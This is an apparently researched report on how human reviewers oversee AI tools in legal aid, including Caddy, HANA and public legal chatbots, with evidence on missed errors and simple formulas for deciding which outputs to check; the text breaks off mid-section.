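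The clearest evidence that an AI label changes an expert's judgment comes from education. In *Why do experts miss AI's errors?*, Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026) gave education experts pieces of student work with a deliberately wrong score, and told them the score came from either a person or an AI. When the score was too harsh, the experts' own marks were 22% further from the correct one if they believed the score came from an AI than if they believed it came from a person. The work and the score were the same, so only the label can explain the difference. A legal aid tool that rates a tenant's sound defence as weak would make a similar mistake, though nobody has shown that housing lawyers respond as these experts did.

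Judges have missed AI errors in real cases too. The R Street Institute's *Due Processing* reports that federal judges in Mississippi and New Jersey had to withdraw rulings that contained made-up quotations and misstated case outcomes. The litigants found the errors after the judges' own checks had failed. But a legal aid client who receives a letter with wrong advice has no opponent with a reason to point out the mistake.

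### Why better tools can leave harder mistakes

There are reasons to think that reviewers will catch a smaller share of the software's mistakes as it improves. Fewer mistakes would mean less harm if that share stayed the same, but if it falls, the problem may shrink less than an office expects.

One reason reviewers miss mistakes is that their attention slips. *Explanatory Engagement Under Rare Anomalous Failure* (2026) summarises the well-documented finding that people miss a signal more often when it is rarer and they have been watching for longer. An adviser who found no mistakes in the last 50 drafts is more likely to skim the next one than an adviser who finds a mistake in every third draft.

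*Looks Fine to Me* (2026) reports an experiment in which people supervised AI agents, programs that carry out a task in several steps. Some of the agents' work contained defects that nothing flagged. Participants dealt with 12 of 24 such defects when the task came straight after a visible failure, but 1 of 11 when one correct task came in between. These numbers are small and the effect may be weaker than it looks, but a single good result seems to have been enough to make people less careful. Those who missed a defect were often highly confident, and stayed so after seeing the outcome of the previous round.

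Training people to check AI output does not reliably keep them checking it. *The Siren's Song of GenAI*, an article in the Australian lawyers' magazine LSJ, describes "verification drift" among some students who had received such training. They began cautiously, then came to trust the fluent text and saw less need to check it. A warning may also change how people check one kind of output but not another. In a Boston University study described in Scientific American, researchers warned students that ChatGPT summarises academic sources inaccurately and struggles with complex mathematics. The students checked the summaries more often, but the warning had no significant effect on how often they checked the mathematics. Similarly, legal aid staff who are warned about both invented cases and missing defences may look up every case but rarely check for missing defences.

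The mistakes also change, because developers can most easily remove the crude ones, such as citations to cases that do not exist, which a program can check against a database. More of the remaining mistakes then involve real sources. *Legal LLM Hallucination Should Be Evaluated as Failure of Legal Warrant* (2026) argues that invented cases are the simplest failure, and that a real citation is reliable only if the source supports the claim for the right court, place and date. In interviews for *How Can AI Augment Access to Justice?* (2025), public defenders, who represent people accused of crimes, said misleading summaries were harder to detect than obvious citation errors. One described a typical answer from a commercial tool about whether Missouri recognises temporary insanity as a defence. The answer said the state's courts were split and cited a case, but the case did not say what the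 tool claimed. A reviewer who only confirmed that the case existed would have approved the answer.

The effect of all this on clients comes down to a short calculation:

**Residual error = tool error rate × (1 − share caught) + errors the reviewer adds**

If an office sends 1,000 letters a year and its tool gets 8% of them wrong, 80 drafts contain mistakes. If the reviewer catches 60% of those and adds no errors of her own, she stops 48, and the other 32, or 3.2% of all letters, reach clients.

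Suppose the supplier now replaces the model, and only 4% of drafts are wrong. If the reviewer still catches 60% of the mistakes, 16 bad letters go out and clients are much better off. If the remaining mistakes are so rare and subtle that she catches only 10%, 36 go out, slightly more than before. At 20%, the number of bad letters would be the same as before. Nobody has measured whether a legal reviewer's performance would fall that far, so the example shows only that a more accurate model does not guarantee fewer bad letters.

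The office would have trouble seeing the difference from its own records. A drop from 48 logged corrections in the first year to 4 in the second could mean that the new model was excellent or that the reviewer had stopped reading, and a manager could reasonably conclude the first. To estimate the share of mistakes caught, the office needs to know about the ones nobody corrected, either from a second, more thorough check or by planting errors on purpose.

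The last term in the formula, the errors reviewers add by overruling correct recommendations, was not small in Los Angeles. The tool was wrong on about 7% of its recommendations. Students caught more than half of these, which by itself would have left less than 4% wrong. Yet the students were wrong about 6% of the time, so at least two or three percentage points must have come from overruling the tool when it was right. A volunteer in a legal aid office might make the same kind of error by deleting an unfamiliar but valid defence from a letter because she thinks the software invented it.

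### Mistakes that are not on the page

A reviewer catches some kinds of error more often than others, which the formula ignores. Suppose 5% of drafts contain something false and 3% leave out something important. The reviewer looks up every source and catches 90% of the false statements, but only 10% of the omissions. She catches 60% of the bad drafts overall, and 3.2% of letters go out wrong. Of the 32 bad letters in a year, 27 leave out something important, so checking every statement perfectly would prevent only the other five.

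Software can also miss omissions. In *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, Litvak (2026) planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers and ran the papers through several AI models and two commercial review tools. The best single system found 71 of the errors, and all the systems together found 93. The seven that no system found were all deletions of information. An office that added an automatic checker to its human reviewer might catch many more false statements but still overlook missing information.

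Omissions may not be especially hard for human reviewers to catch, though. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026) cites an experiment in which physicians reviewed AI-drafted messages to patients that contained planted errors. The physicians caught about a quarter to a third of the omissions, and about the same share of the objective errors. They presumably noticed omissions because they knew what a good reply should contain, as an experienced housing lawyer would with a routine eviction. This is evidence against the idea that people can't spot omissions by reading only the draft. But the physicians still missed most errors of both kinds. If legal reviewers caught 30% of bad drafts and a tool got 8% of letters wrong, 5.6% of letters would still be wrong after review.

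Redoing the research by hand would not find everything either. The answer key that Afane and colleagues used came from attorneys at the US Department of Labor, who spend more than six months compiling it. Yet in five states the attorneys had missed provisions for people who start a business while claiming unemployment benefit, and the AI tool STARA found those provisions.

The Los Angeles assistant addresses part of the problem by assessing the seven requirements one at a time. If a file contains no sworn declaration, the reviewer should see "Not Satisfied" next to that item, which she can then check. This works because the law sets out in advance what the file must contain. Nobody can write a complete list of the arguments that might help a tenant, but a list of the usual ones would reveal many gaps.

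### Oversight in use

All this evidence comes from experiments, many of them outside law. There is almost no evidence on tools already in use. UK policy and judicial guidance treat human oversight as the main safeguard, but Sargeant's July 2026 review for the Nuffield Foundation found no evaluation of a UK deployment that tested that oversight.

The public may not demand a test of whether reviewers catch the software's mistakes. Chen, Hermstrüwer and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating the judicial human–AI fairness gap*, asked 7,651 people to judge decisions on sentencing, bail and arbitration. Participants considered an algorithm's decision less fair than a human judge's, but overall the difference disappeared when a human reviewed the algorithm's recommendation, even minimally. An organisation can therefore gain much of the public trust that comes with human review while doing very little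 reviewing.

British evaluators have mostly measured the mistakes that staff noticed. In the Department for Business and Trade's trial of Copilot, 22% of respondents said they had identified a hallucination and 43% said they had not, but the survey could not count hallucinations that nobody recognised. The developers of Caddy, the Citizens Advice assistant, report that 80% of its answers were good enough to pass to advisers without revision. They have not published how they decided this, so the figure could reflect good answers, lenient checking or both.

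The Home Office came closest to looking for over-reliance, in its 2025 evaluation of two AI tools piloted for asylum cases. One of them summarises asylum interviews. Technical specialists read every summary before a decision-maker could use it and removed 9% because they were inaccurate or incomplete, so decision-makers saw a cleaner set than the software had produced. The evaluators asked some decision-makers whether the summaries had influenced their decisions, and none thought so. People who rely too much on a tool are unlikely to know it, and the evaluators cautioned that these were self-reports and that a full rollout would need continued monitoring for over-reliance.

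## Where in the work should a person decide, and what should the tool show them?

Reviewers miss mistakes even when they try hard, so where an office places them in the work matters a great deal. A reviewer may know the law or the client, but not both. She may see an answer before anyone uses it or a week later, and she may be able to stop it or only comment on it.

### Caddy: a supervisor approves the answer

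At Citizens Advice, trainee advisers used to message a supervisor when they couldn't answer a client's question. As demand grew, supervisors fell behind and clients waited longer. A group of local branches in Greater Manchester built the first version of Caddy in about four weeks, then developed it with i.AI, the British government's Incubator for Artificial Intelligence.

SCVO's *Building Caddy* (2025) and Stanford Law School's *How AI is Augmenting Human-Led Legal Advice at Citizens Advice* both draw on talks by Stuart Pearson of Citizens Advice to describe how Caddy works. An adviser helping a client types a question into the office's ordinary chat program. Caddy searches Citizens Advice's own guidance and the government website GOV.UK, and a language model drafts an answer with links. The draft goes first to a supervisor, who can edit it, add context in a box, and press a thumbs-up or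 thumbs-down button. If she approves it, the adviser receives the answer with her comments and explains it to the client in his own words.

The client therefore gets two checks from people who know different things. The supervisor knows more law but sees only the question the adviser typed. If the adviser leaves out that a client facing homelessness is pregnant, the supervisor can't tell that anything is missing. The adviser is on the phone with the client, but a trainee may not know that pregnancy matters. Organisations that give immigration advice in the UK also need accreditation, and Pearson said Caddy fits this requirement because a supervisor working under the organisation's accreditation validates each answer.

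i.AI tested Caddy in a randomised controlled trial. According to UKAuthority's *i.AI to extend use of Caddy customer service AI assistant*, the results come from more than 1,000 calls in which advisers used it. Answers usually came back within about four minutes, including the supervisor's check. Advisers with Caddy were more than twice as likely as the control group to say they felt confident giving advice, and one and a half times as likely to say they had resolved the client's problem. i.AI's project summary, *Caddy*, presents the last result as if advisers had actually resolved more problems, but Sargeant points out that it comes from their own survey answers. Confidence is also a weak measure of a safeguard, because an adviser can be confident in a wrong answer.

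The four-minute figure is also hard to interpret. i.AI compared it with the time an adviser would need just to type a reply of similar length, about 400 words, without any research. Stanford Law School instead gives an earlier response time of ten minutes, and calls the drop to four a 50% cut when it would be 60%. Whichever comparison is right, the supervisor could seldom have read the reply and opened its sources in four minutes, because most people need one and a half to two minutes to read 400 words.

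Sargeant found that i.AI had not published the trial's methods in full by July 2026. At that time, *Insights*, i.AI's index of its evaluations and blog posts, listed evaluations of two other tools but only a March 2025 blog post about Caddy. One of the evaluations concluded that users of Extract, which digitises planning records, had to review and correct its output to get good records. A comparable study of Caddy could test whether the supervisors' approvals were right, which the 80% approval rate does not show.

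By September 2026, more than 40 local offices were using Caddy and over 70 were waiting for it, according to i.AI's *Building better frontline services*. The aim is to reach all 250 in England and Wales. Staff may no longer check every answer. The earlier project summary described staff as always reviewing Caddy's output, but the newer page describes the tool as sending answers for human checks "when needed". i.AI gives no reason for the new wording, which may just be looser drafting.

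It would fit what Pearson described in March 2025, though. Some advisers wanted to approve low-risk answers themselves instead of waiting for a supervisor, and the team was exploring this for experienced staff. The team also hoped to build a bank of vetted answers that would need no supervisor. When someone at the SCVO session asked whether the supervisor was an unnecessary step, Pearson called the role a crucial safeguard, but he also said the team planned to automate answers that were consistently correct.

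### HANA: the person on the phone checks first

At the Legal Aid Society in New York, the person taking the call does the first check. The Society's Housing Justice Helpline answers about 17,000 calls a year from tenants without full legal representation. Fifteen paralegals take the calls, and three attorneys supervise them. The paralegals used to rely on a 180-page manual, the internet and a chat line to the attorneys, and calls averaged more than 45 minutes. Columbia Law School's technology clinic worked with the Society to build them an assistant called HANA (Housing Access Navigator Assistant).

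*Generative Artificial Intelligence with a Human Touch* (Johnson, 2026) sets out the three principles behind HANA. Johnson directed the clinic, so the account comes from one of HANA's builders. "Human touch" means that only staff use HANA and that they are responsible for the advice. "Expert oversight" means that HANA answers only from material that the Society's housing experts wrote or approved, and that those experts review its accuracy every week. "Data privacy" means that staff never type in anything that identifies a caller. HANA, which runs on OpenAI's GPT-4o, also keeps no memory of earlier sessions.

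A paralegal listens to the caller, reduces the problem to a question and types it into HANA. HANA lists the relevant legal issues, then gives "Concise Advice" in under 100 words and links to the Society's guides. In Johnson's example, a caller wants to know whether her landlord can evict her for keeping a dog. HANA's first answer covers the city's pet law. The paralegal learns that the caller lives in public housing and asks about the rules there, which allow one registered dog under 25 pounds if the breed is not prohibited. The first answer is sound in general but incomplete for this caller, and HANA can complete it only because the paralegal found out where she lives.

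Three attorneys could not approve every answer, since 17,000 calls a year is more than 20 per attorney per working day. Instead, the housing experts listed "supervisor triggers", issues such as disability that require a paralegal to consult an attorney before advising. The builders instructed HANA to check each question against the list and flag any triggers that apply in bold type for the paralegal.

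This saves the attorneys' time for difficult calls, but the software that flags questions for an attorney is the same software that might misread them. If the paralegal never mentions the caller's disability, or HANA misses it, no warning appears. A short checklist of the same triggers for the paralegal would give the office a second way to catch these cases without relying on the model.

By the time Johnson wrote, paralegals had used HANA to help more than 1,200 callers. During testing, the average call became about 30% shorter. If that held for every call on the helpline, it would free roughly 3,800 hours a year, minus the time experts spend on weekly reviews. About 32% of callers now get an email summarising the advice in their preferred language, and the Society hopes to raise this to 85%. Johnson does not explain how the team measured the reduction in call length, and he gives no figure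 for how often HANA's answers were right. For tenants, the most important test would be a comparison of the advice they received with and without HANA.

### Who is in a position to notice

Some checks are quick because the reviewer already knows the facts. Money Advice Trust's *Harnessing AI to transform confirmation of advice letters* describes a tool that drafts the letter a debt client receives after speaking to an adviser. The tool produced more than 500 letters in two pilots. Over 45% were ready to send without changes, and another 47% needed less than two or three minutes of editing. These are the charity's own figures, but they are plausible for this task because an adviser who has just had the conversation can check the letter against her memory. She is less likely to notice a mistake in her original advice, since an accurate letter will repeat it.

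The table compares these arrangements by what the reviewer can do and what she is likely to miss. For the letters, the reviewer is assumed to be the adviser who gave the advice.

| Arrangement | Who checks, and when | What they can do | What they are likely to miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Caddy, as piloted | A supervisor, before the adviser sees the answer | Edit, approve or reject it | Facts the adviser left out of the question |
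| HANA, during a call | The paralegal, and an attorney on listed issues | Ask again, disregard the answer, or get an attorney's view | Issues that neither the caller nor HANA raises |
| HANA, each week | Housing experts | Correct the sources and instructions | Harm from advice that callers have already followed |
| Debt advice letters | The adviser, before the letter goes out | Edit or rewrite it | A mistake in her own advice |

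An office with many new volunteers has more reason to copy Caddy, because a volunteer who doesn't know the law can't do a HANA paralegal's job. Where staff are experienced, having a supervisor read every answer may delay the answers without improving them much. Either way, the office still needs the experts' periodic review, because it is the only check in the table that can correct the same mistake for all later callers.

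### Which work lawyers would hand over

Criminal defence lawyers have given some of the most detailed answers about where they want AI. For *How Can AI Augment Access to Justice?*, researchers at Princeton interviewed 17 people with experience of public defence in the United States between March 2025 and March 2026. Most (59%) had never used AI professionally.

Sixteen of the 17 interviewees were eager to use AI to review evidence. Prosecutors send them police reports, phone recordings and hours of body-camera video, often more than they can get through. One interviewee had a case with over 100,000 records, many of them duplicates. Another received 12 hours of video, perhaps ten of them unrelated to the crime. Interviewees wanted transcripts, summaries, and a timestamp for when an officer reads a suspect his rights.

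A lawyer can check a timestamp in a minute by playing the recording, but it's harder to check that the software has flagged everything relevant in the other 11 hours. Some interviewees said they would still watch the recordings themselves, especially as a case progressed. Even an imperfect search helps if nobody would otherwise have had time to watch a recording, but the client may be worse off if it leads a lawyer to skip one she would have watched.

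The interviewees saw a smaller role for AI in legal research and client letters. Eight mentioned quick overviews of a large body of law, such as how every state treats a particular defence. Four used general chatbots to put messages into plainer language or were open to doing so. Few wanted AI to write motions, partly because their offices already share templates and past motions.

The interviewees wanted to keep courtroom advocacy, defence strategy and the relationship with the client for themselves. In court, a lawyer can't stop in the middle of an argument to verify what the software suggests. Strategy depends on what the client wants and on the habits of local judges and prosecutors, which aren't recorded in written opinions. One interviewee said that in Washington, D.C., for example, people charged with minor offences have almost no incentive to plead guilty, because the immediate penalties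 are small but the record is lasting. Another thought that clients would not confide their deepest secrets to a computer.

Some of these reasons would weaken if the software improved. A tool that was almost never wrong could help in the middle of an argument, and an office could give it notes on local judges. The client would still have the right to choose her own aims, and she would still need someone she trusts. "Clients have a right to counsel, not to machines," one interviewee said. An office that gives intake interviews to software because the transcripts look accurate may lose information that clients would have given a person.

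A medical study offers some support for keeping judgments about a person's circumstances with staff. i.AI tested a system called Medguard on real patient data, and experts reviewed 277 cases. The system detected all the known prescribing problems, but it both identified every relevant issue and recommended the right action in only 46.9% of cases. i.AI concluded that the system's main weakness was reasoning about the patient's context, rather than medical knowledge. A housing tool with information on every defence to eviction could similarly fail to identify which one fits the tenant.

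The interviews record the opinions of only 17 volunteers, whom the researchers found by contacting more than 150 lawyers directly. A civil legal aid office also has fewer video recordings and many more letters, so it might give AI different work. All 17 wanted a person to verify what AI produces. One warned that lawyers short of time would be tempted to accept it without checking, so the design of the screen matters.

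### What to put on the screen

When a tool links a statement to the exact passage behind it, a person can check the statement by reading that passage instead of searching for it. The Los Angeles default judgment assistant worked this way, and the students who used it were faster and more accurate. In the Home Office's pilot of asylum interview summaries, staff reported reviewing transcripts 23 minutes (32%) faster on average. Some saved little time when a summary had no references to the transcript, presumably because they had to find each passage themselves.

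An answer presented to suit a reviewer may not suit the client. dxw's *Experimenting with generative AI to support delivery officers at DfE* (2026) describes a three-month experiment at England's Department for Education, where specialists answer policy questions from colleagues in the regions. Answers that cited specific sections of the guidance suited the specialists, but other staff found them hard to follow. The team then used different voices for different parts of an answer. A legal aid tool could show the adviser each statement with its source and write a separate version for the client in plain language. The adviser would have to check the plain version too, because simplifying a rule can remove its exceptions.

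The best evidence on long documents comes from an experiment by Nielsen and others, in which highlighting saved law students time but summaries alone did not. Highlighting also leaves the surrounding text in view. If a tenancy agreement allows the landlord to end the tenancy on two months' notice "except during the fixed term", a summary may drop the exception, but a reader of the highlighted page may well see it. This is less likely in longer files, because an adviser will probably skip the pages without highlights.

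A tool can also split its work into parts that a person can check one at a time. In *Designing Human-AI System for Legal Research*, Guan, Zou and colleagues (2025) studied case-law searches in China by watching and interviewing five legal practitioners, most of them junior lawyers. The researchers argue that most legal AI tools let the user control only the question and the final answer. The practitioners thought AI should assist with their way of working instead of automating it. They moved back and forth between choosing search terms, reading cases and recording what they found, and the researchers propose a tool that helps with each step separately.

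One practitioner said that some Chinese courts write "year-end bonus" and others "annual performance bonus" for the same thing, so a search for one phrase misses cases that use the other. If the tool shows its search terms before it answers, a lawyer can add the missing phrase in seconds. She couldn't tell from the final answer alone which cases were missing. Guan and colleagues studied what lawyers need and did not test whether this design makes them more accurate. The Los Angeles assistant, which split its work in this way, is better evidence for the general approach, although it did not help with every requirement.

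The reviewer could also decide before she sees the software's suggestion. If the Los Angeles students who followed wrong recommendations had first recorded their own answers, some would at least have noticed that their answers differed from the software's. The trial did not test this approach, so the case for it is inferred from how people go wrong when using the tool.

Deciding first also takes time. It works better for short questions, such as whether a notice gave the tenant enough days, than for whole letters, because an adviser who has already written her own letter doesn't need a draft. For a letter, she could instead spend a minute listing the defences she expects, then open the draft and look for them. The list would especially help her notice omissions, since she could compare the draft with it. HANA's opening screen includes an instruction to exercise independent judgment, but no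 explanation of how to do so.

Sometimes a tool is safest when it shows that it has no answer. HANA's builders told it to use only its approved material, then tried to make it break that rule by typing that they had stepped on a rusty nail, and that a tenant had called wanting to evict her landlord. Vague questions had produced worse answers in Caddy's pilot, so its team planned to have the tool ask follow-up questions.

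A model's stated confidence is a poor guide to its mistakes, so it is safer to decide in advance which topics need a person, although a tool that declines too often saves no work. dxw found that its assistants could not answer questions that needed judgment, local context or discussion with other teams. They also seemed less useful when the source documents covered many parts of a complicated field.

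### Approval before an irreversible step

Whatever other checks an office uses, a person should approve anything the office can't take back. An adviser can discard a bad draft, but she can't undo sending a letter in which a tenant appears to admit owing disputed rent, because the landlord may show it to the court. Court filings carry the same risk, as does an email telling a client that her deadline is Friday when it is Thursday. HANA drafts its follow-up emails in seconds, but a member of staff who speaks the caller's language reviews each translated summary before it goes out.

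The office can enforce this rule through software permissions that let the tool save a draft but allow only a staff member to send or file it. A single button that releases forty letters at once would technically satisfy the rule, but it wouldn't require anyone to make a decision about each letter. The reviewer needs to see each letter next to the documents it relies on and be able to hold one back while the rest go out.

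Waiting for approval can cause irreversible harm. If a defence is due at noon and the only supervisor is in court, the office may miss the deadline even though a good draft is in the queue. The queue should show deadlines and name a second person who can approve drafts. Some decisions are also harder to reverse than they look. For example, a person who is refused help may never come back to have the refusal corrected.

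### Which other outputs are worth checking

For everything else, an office with limited time can compare what a check is likely to prevent with what it costs:

**Check an output when: chance of a mistake × chance of catching it × harm > cost of checking**

The harm a check prevents and the time it takes have to be measured in the same unit, and minutes are convenient. In an invented example, a letter responding to an eviction notice has a 5% chance of containing a serious mistake, the reviewer catches 70% of such mistakes, and one that gets through takes 600 minutes to put right. The check takes five minutes and prevents an average of 21 minutes of harm (5% × 70% × 600), so it is well worth doing.

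Suppose a reply gives the address of the legal aid office. The chance of a mistake is 2%, a reviewer would catch 90% of mistakes, and a wrong address delays the client by 15 minutes. Checking the reply takes one minute and saves the client about 0.3 minutes on average (2% × 90% × 15), so the office shouldn't check each reply. It can check the guidance the tool uses instead. If 400 people ask for the address each month and the guidance still lists the old one, a single correction fixes every later reply. These figures wouldn't apply to a courthouse address given on the morning of a hearing, because a tenant who goes to the wrong building could lose her case.

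The chance of catching a mistake matters as much as the other two terms. If the reviewer of eviction letters is tired and catches only 10% of mistakes, her five-minute check prevents three minutes of harm. The formula then implies that she should stop checking, but the letters are as dangerous as before. The sensible response is to improve the check, for example by linking each statement to its source or giving her fewer letters.

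The office should also subtract the harm that reviewers do. If this reviewer spoils 1% of the sound letters, perhaps by deleting a valid defence, and each takes 600 minutes to put right, the average loss is 5.7 minutes per letter (95% × 1% × 600). The check still prevents about 15 minutes of harm per letter after this loss is subtracted.

The same arithmetic can help decide when Caddy's advisers should be able to approve their own answers. Suppose that 5% of answers contain a mistake that would take 600 minutes to put right, and that a supervisor spends five minutes checking each answer and catches half of the mistakes she sees. An experienced adviser who catches 70% of mistakes leaves 1.5% of answers wrong, so the supervisor's check saves an average of 4.5 minutes of correction per answer, slightly less than the time it takes. A trainee who catches 10% leaves 4.5% wrong, and the same check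 saves 13.5 minutes. On these figures, the team's idea of letting only experienced advisers approve low-risk answers is reasonable, but Citizens Advice would need real error rates, by adviser and by topic, to decide which advisers should approve which answers.

### Whose harm counts

A serious objection to any calculation of this kind is that the office spends the time on the check while the client bears most of the harm. The 600 minutes in the eviction example are staff time spent correcting the letter, so an office that did less for the clients it harmed would have less reason to check under the formula. Suppose an office responds to a mistake only by spending 30 minutes closing the file. By the formula, its check would prevent only about one minute of harm (5% × 70% × 30), so it would have no reason to check.

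The office should therefore count the client's losses as well as its own. It can estimate the hours she spends at court or looking for another flat, but it can't measure the loss of a home in minutes. Johnson mentions effects on mental health, hospital visits, education and earnings. Any number the office chose for these losses would be arbitrary, and a manager under pressure could lower it until the check no longer seemed worthwhile.

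It would be better to leave the most serious matters out of the calculation. The office would check every output that could lead a client to lose her home, income, immigration status or safety, and use the formula to divide the remaining time. Checking would still take time away from other people who need help. Twelve five-minute checks take an hour, which an adviser could have spent helping a tenant the office turned away, who may also lose her home. The office still has to decide how thorough each check should be, and it can at least use the formula to compare how much good an hour does in different places. In the examples above, an hour on eviction letters prevents about 250 minutes of harm, compared with about 16 for address replies.

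The people harmed by a tool's mistakes could help decide which mistakes count as grave. Manchester Metropolitan University recruited a panel of members of the public and taught them about AI. Citizens Advice presented Caddy to the panel, which commented on Caddy's risks and features. A legal aid office could show a similar panel a list of the mistakes its tool makes and ask which ones a person must always look for.

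## Can a chatbot answer the public without a lawyer reading each reply?

With enough preparation and follow-up, a chatbot can probably give the public mostly accurate legal information on everyday problems without a lawyer reading each reply first. The evidence comes mainly from one Canadian project, whose lawyers read every conversation afterwards. Nobody has yet shown that people who use such a chatbot do better in their cases than people who don't.

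Caddy and HANA put a trained person between the software and the client. A tenant who uses a chatbot on a legal aid website at night reads its reply alone, so staff have to exercise control before or after the conversation. Beforehand, they can choose the texts the chatbot draws on, test its answers, restrict its topics and decide which questions it should pass to a person. Afterward, they can review the conversation and correct the sources or instructions for the next user.

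The table lists five legal chatbots and one that a city government ran, with the main figure available for each.

| Chatbot | Topics | Who checks it, and how | Main figure available |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beagle+, British Columbia | Everyday legal problems | Lawyers, by reading conversations after release | Over 99% of 5,300 conversations accurate |
| AVA, Alaska | Probate | Court staff, with test questions | 91 test questions, later 15 or 16 |
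| LIA, North Carolina | Housing, domestic violence and other civil problems | Volunteer lawyers, with test questions | About 50,000 conversations in six months |
| Bailey B., Florida | Landlord and tenant | Legal staff, by choosing the sources | Up to 40 types of document planned |
| JusticeBot, Québec | Landlord and tenant | Its designers, by writing the rules | Right legal issue in 93.5% of cases |
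| MyCity, New York City | Business rules, later other city services | City staff, with weekly reports | 84.8% to 92.7% accurate, by the auditors' count |

### Choosing the sources and the topics

The chatbot Beagle+ draws its replies from two websites maintained by People's Law School, a non-profit in British Columbia. Volunteer lawyers help by checking the content. People's Law School's *Beagle+* explains that the team regularly copies the sites into a searchable database, so a correction to a web page also corrects the chatbot's source. Court staff in Alaska used a more laborious method for the Alaska Virtual Assistant (AVA), rewriting the court's guidance as pairs of questions and answers, according to Cyberjustice Laboratory's *AI as a Gateway to Justice*.

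A chatbot can give bad replies even when its sources are good. Cyberjustice Laboratory reports that Beagle+ at first reinforced the common but false belief that private car sales are always final. The model had probably learned this from its training text, which the team does not control.

Bay Area Legal Services, a non-profit law firm in Tampa, launched Bailey B., a chatbot for Florida tenants, on 17 February 2026. In WUSF's *This AI chatbot helps renters know their rights*, Kezia Hill, who oversees the chatbot's training, calls its information verified because attorneys supplied it. That is a good reason to trust the sources, but the model writes each tenant a new reply that no attorney has read. Hill also warns that the chatbot may hallucinate or give an answer that is not quite right if the material leaves something out.

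Limiting a chatbot to a few topics makes it easier to complete its sources and design its tests. AVA covers only probate, the court process for settling a dead person's estate. Bailey B. covers common landlord-tenant problems such as eviction notices, repairs and deposits. It can also draft a few basic legal documents, including a motion to determine rent. A tenant could file that motion the same evening, so the tenant herself approves this irreversible step.

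Québec's JusticeBot has an even narrower scope. It leads users through a fixed series of questions about landlord-tenant disputes and shows them earlier cases like theirs, without writing any text of its own. Sargeant describes an experiment in which ChatGPT invented case references while JusticeBot did not, because it can only retrieve stored cases. In surveys, 63% of JusticeBot's users felt they understood their situation better, and 66% understood their next steps.

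JusticeBot identified the relevant legal issue in 93.5% of cases, so about one user in fifteen could follow accurate questions about the wrong problem. A tenant can also misunderstand a question, and somebody has to update the rules when the law changes. But a lawyer can inspect all the rules in advance, which nobody can do with a language model's replies.

Narrow tools also lose users. The UK's Ministry of Justice tested a chatbot about child arrangements for 12 days in 2020. Of 1,121 visitors, 26% started a conversation, and 15% of those, about 44 people, continued after the first exchange. Users described it as a closed loop. But referrals to outside support reportedly tripled, so the chatbot may have helped most by sending people elsewhere.

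### Passing a question to a person

Some questions on topics a chatbot covers still need a person. For example, people tell LIA, the Legal Information Assistant on Legal Aid of North Carolina's website, "I'm being kicked out. What do I do?" An adviser would ask who is evicting them, whether they have court papers and what date is on the papers. A chatbot can ask some follow-up questions too. When someone asks AVA whether they need to go to court, it asks about the type of probate, the value of the estate and the documents they have.

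A user's answers could also prompt the chatbot to refer them to a person. If the tenant types that her hearing is tomorrow, the chatbot should give her the number of somebody who can help today before it explains the law. This works only if somebody answers the phone, and an office that turns away half the people who ask for help may have nobody free.

Distress is another reason to involve a person. Sargeant describes a 2013 test of EQUALS, a rule-based tool that explained British equality law to people with mental health problems. Seven of the 22 participants learned from it that mental illness could count as a disability. But three became distressed while using it, and the researchers judged two unsuited to using it alone. A domestic violence chatbot could also distress its users, and its operator would not see it happen.

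### Why 70% and 99% measure different things

Sargeant reports that Beagle+ was about 70% accurate on 42 challenging questions before its launch and, after many changes, over 99% accurate on 5,300 conversations that lawyers reviewed. The chatbot improved, but the difference between the two figures doesn't measure by how much, because the questions were so different.

People's Law School's *How to test a GenAI chatbot* (2025) explains how the team chose the 42 questions. Real people had asked all of them, but the team avoided easy ones, which it says generative AI nearly always handles well. Eight were high-risk questions that the websites answered well. Another 17 were nuanced questions that the websites did not answer, included to see what the chatbot would do without a source. Five needed up-to-date law, and the other 12 came from recent conversations. The 5,300 conversations consisted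 of what the public typed, including easy questions.

Suppose a chatbot answers every easy question correctly but only 70% of hard ones. If 3% of the public's questions are hard, the same chatbot would score 70% on a test of hard questions and 99.1% on a test with the public's mix of questions. People with hard questions would still get a wrong answer 30% of the time.

The 70% is also hard to match with the published results. Three lawyers rated each reply's value to the user and whether it was safe, meaning legally accurate on points that affect someone's rights or next steps. Even the earliest version, which ran on OpenAI's GPT-3.5 in September 2023, gave 35 safe replies out of 42, or 83%. The last version in the published data, from November 2023, gave 41, or 98%. The lawyers found 74% of the earliest version's replies valuable, so the 70% may reflect usefulness as well as accuracy.

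The team asked the chatbot the same 42 questions in seven rounds and revised the model's instructions between some rounds. Reusing the questions is a sensible way to find faults, but it tends to inflate the later scores because the developers know which questions the chatbot has to answer correctly. The lawyers rated the one remaining bad reply "very unsafe".

Neither Sargeant nor Runyon (2025), in *Chatbots for justice*, explains what counted as an inaccurate conversation in the 99% figure. The people who built the chatbot also reviewed the conversations. Both figures describe earlier versions of Beagle+, which now runs on GPT-5.4. Even so, the lawyers' review of thousands of real conversations is better evidence than there is for any other legal chatbot in the table.

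Accuracy of "over 99%" across 5,300 conversations means that fewer than 53 contained a mistake. Some of those mistakes may have been trivial. A useful report would include how many could have caused somebody to lose a home or a claim, or to miss a deadline.

Users' ratings can't fill this gap. In 2024, 79% of users said Beagle+ was helpful. People's Law School's *Beagle+ fetches access to justice* compares this with 77% for legal professionals in a national survey. But the people in the two surveys had different problems, and someone who has read a clear, friendly but wrong answer may well call it helpful.

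### What 16 questions can show

Stacey Marz, administrative director of Alaska's court system, hoped the chatbot AVA would replicate the help a human facilitator gives on the system's family law helpline, according to the NBC News report in the AI Incident Database. The team planned a three-month project and spent more than fifteen months on it. "We need to be 100% accurate, and that's really difficult with this technology," Marz said, quoted in Slashdot's *What Happened When Alaska's Court System Tried Answering Questions*.

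The team wrote 91 questions that court users might ask, put each one to AVA and assessed the answer. Some answers contained legal principles that the model had wrongly inferred. LawDroid, which built AVA, then refined the chatbot's responses. Sargeant reports that the review took more labour than the team could sustain, so the team cut the list to 16 questions. Court Leader's Advantage (2026), a podcast for court managers, gives the number as 15 and adds that the team cut the list after several rounds with the longer version. AVA opened to the public in January 2026, but its operators have not published its accuracy.

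Suppose AVA answered every question correctly. A perfect score on a short test would still leave a lot of uncertainty. If a chatbot gets a share *p* of answers wrong, the chance that it makes no mistakes on *n* randomly chosen questions is (1 − *p*) multiplied by itself *n* times. Statisticians usually take as the upper bound the error rate at which a perfect score would happen only 5% of the time:

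**Upper bound on the error rate = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)**

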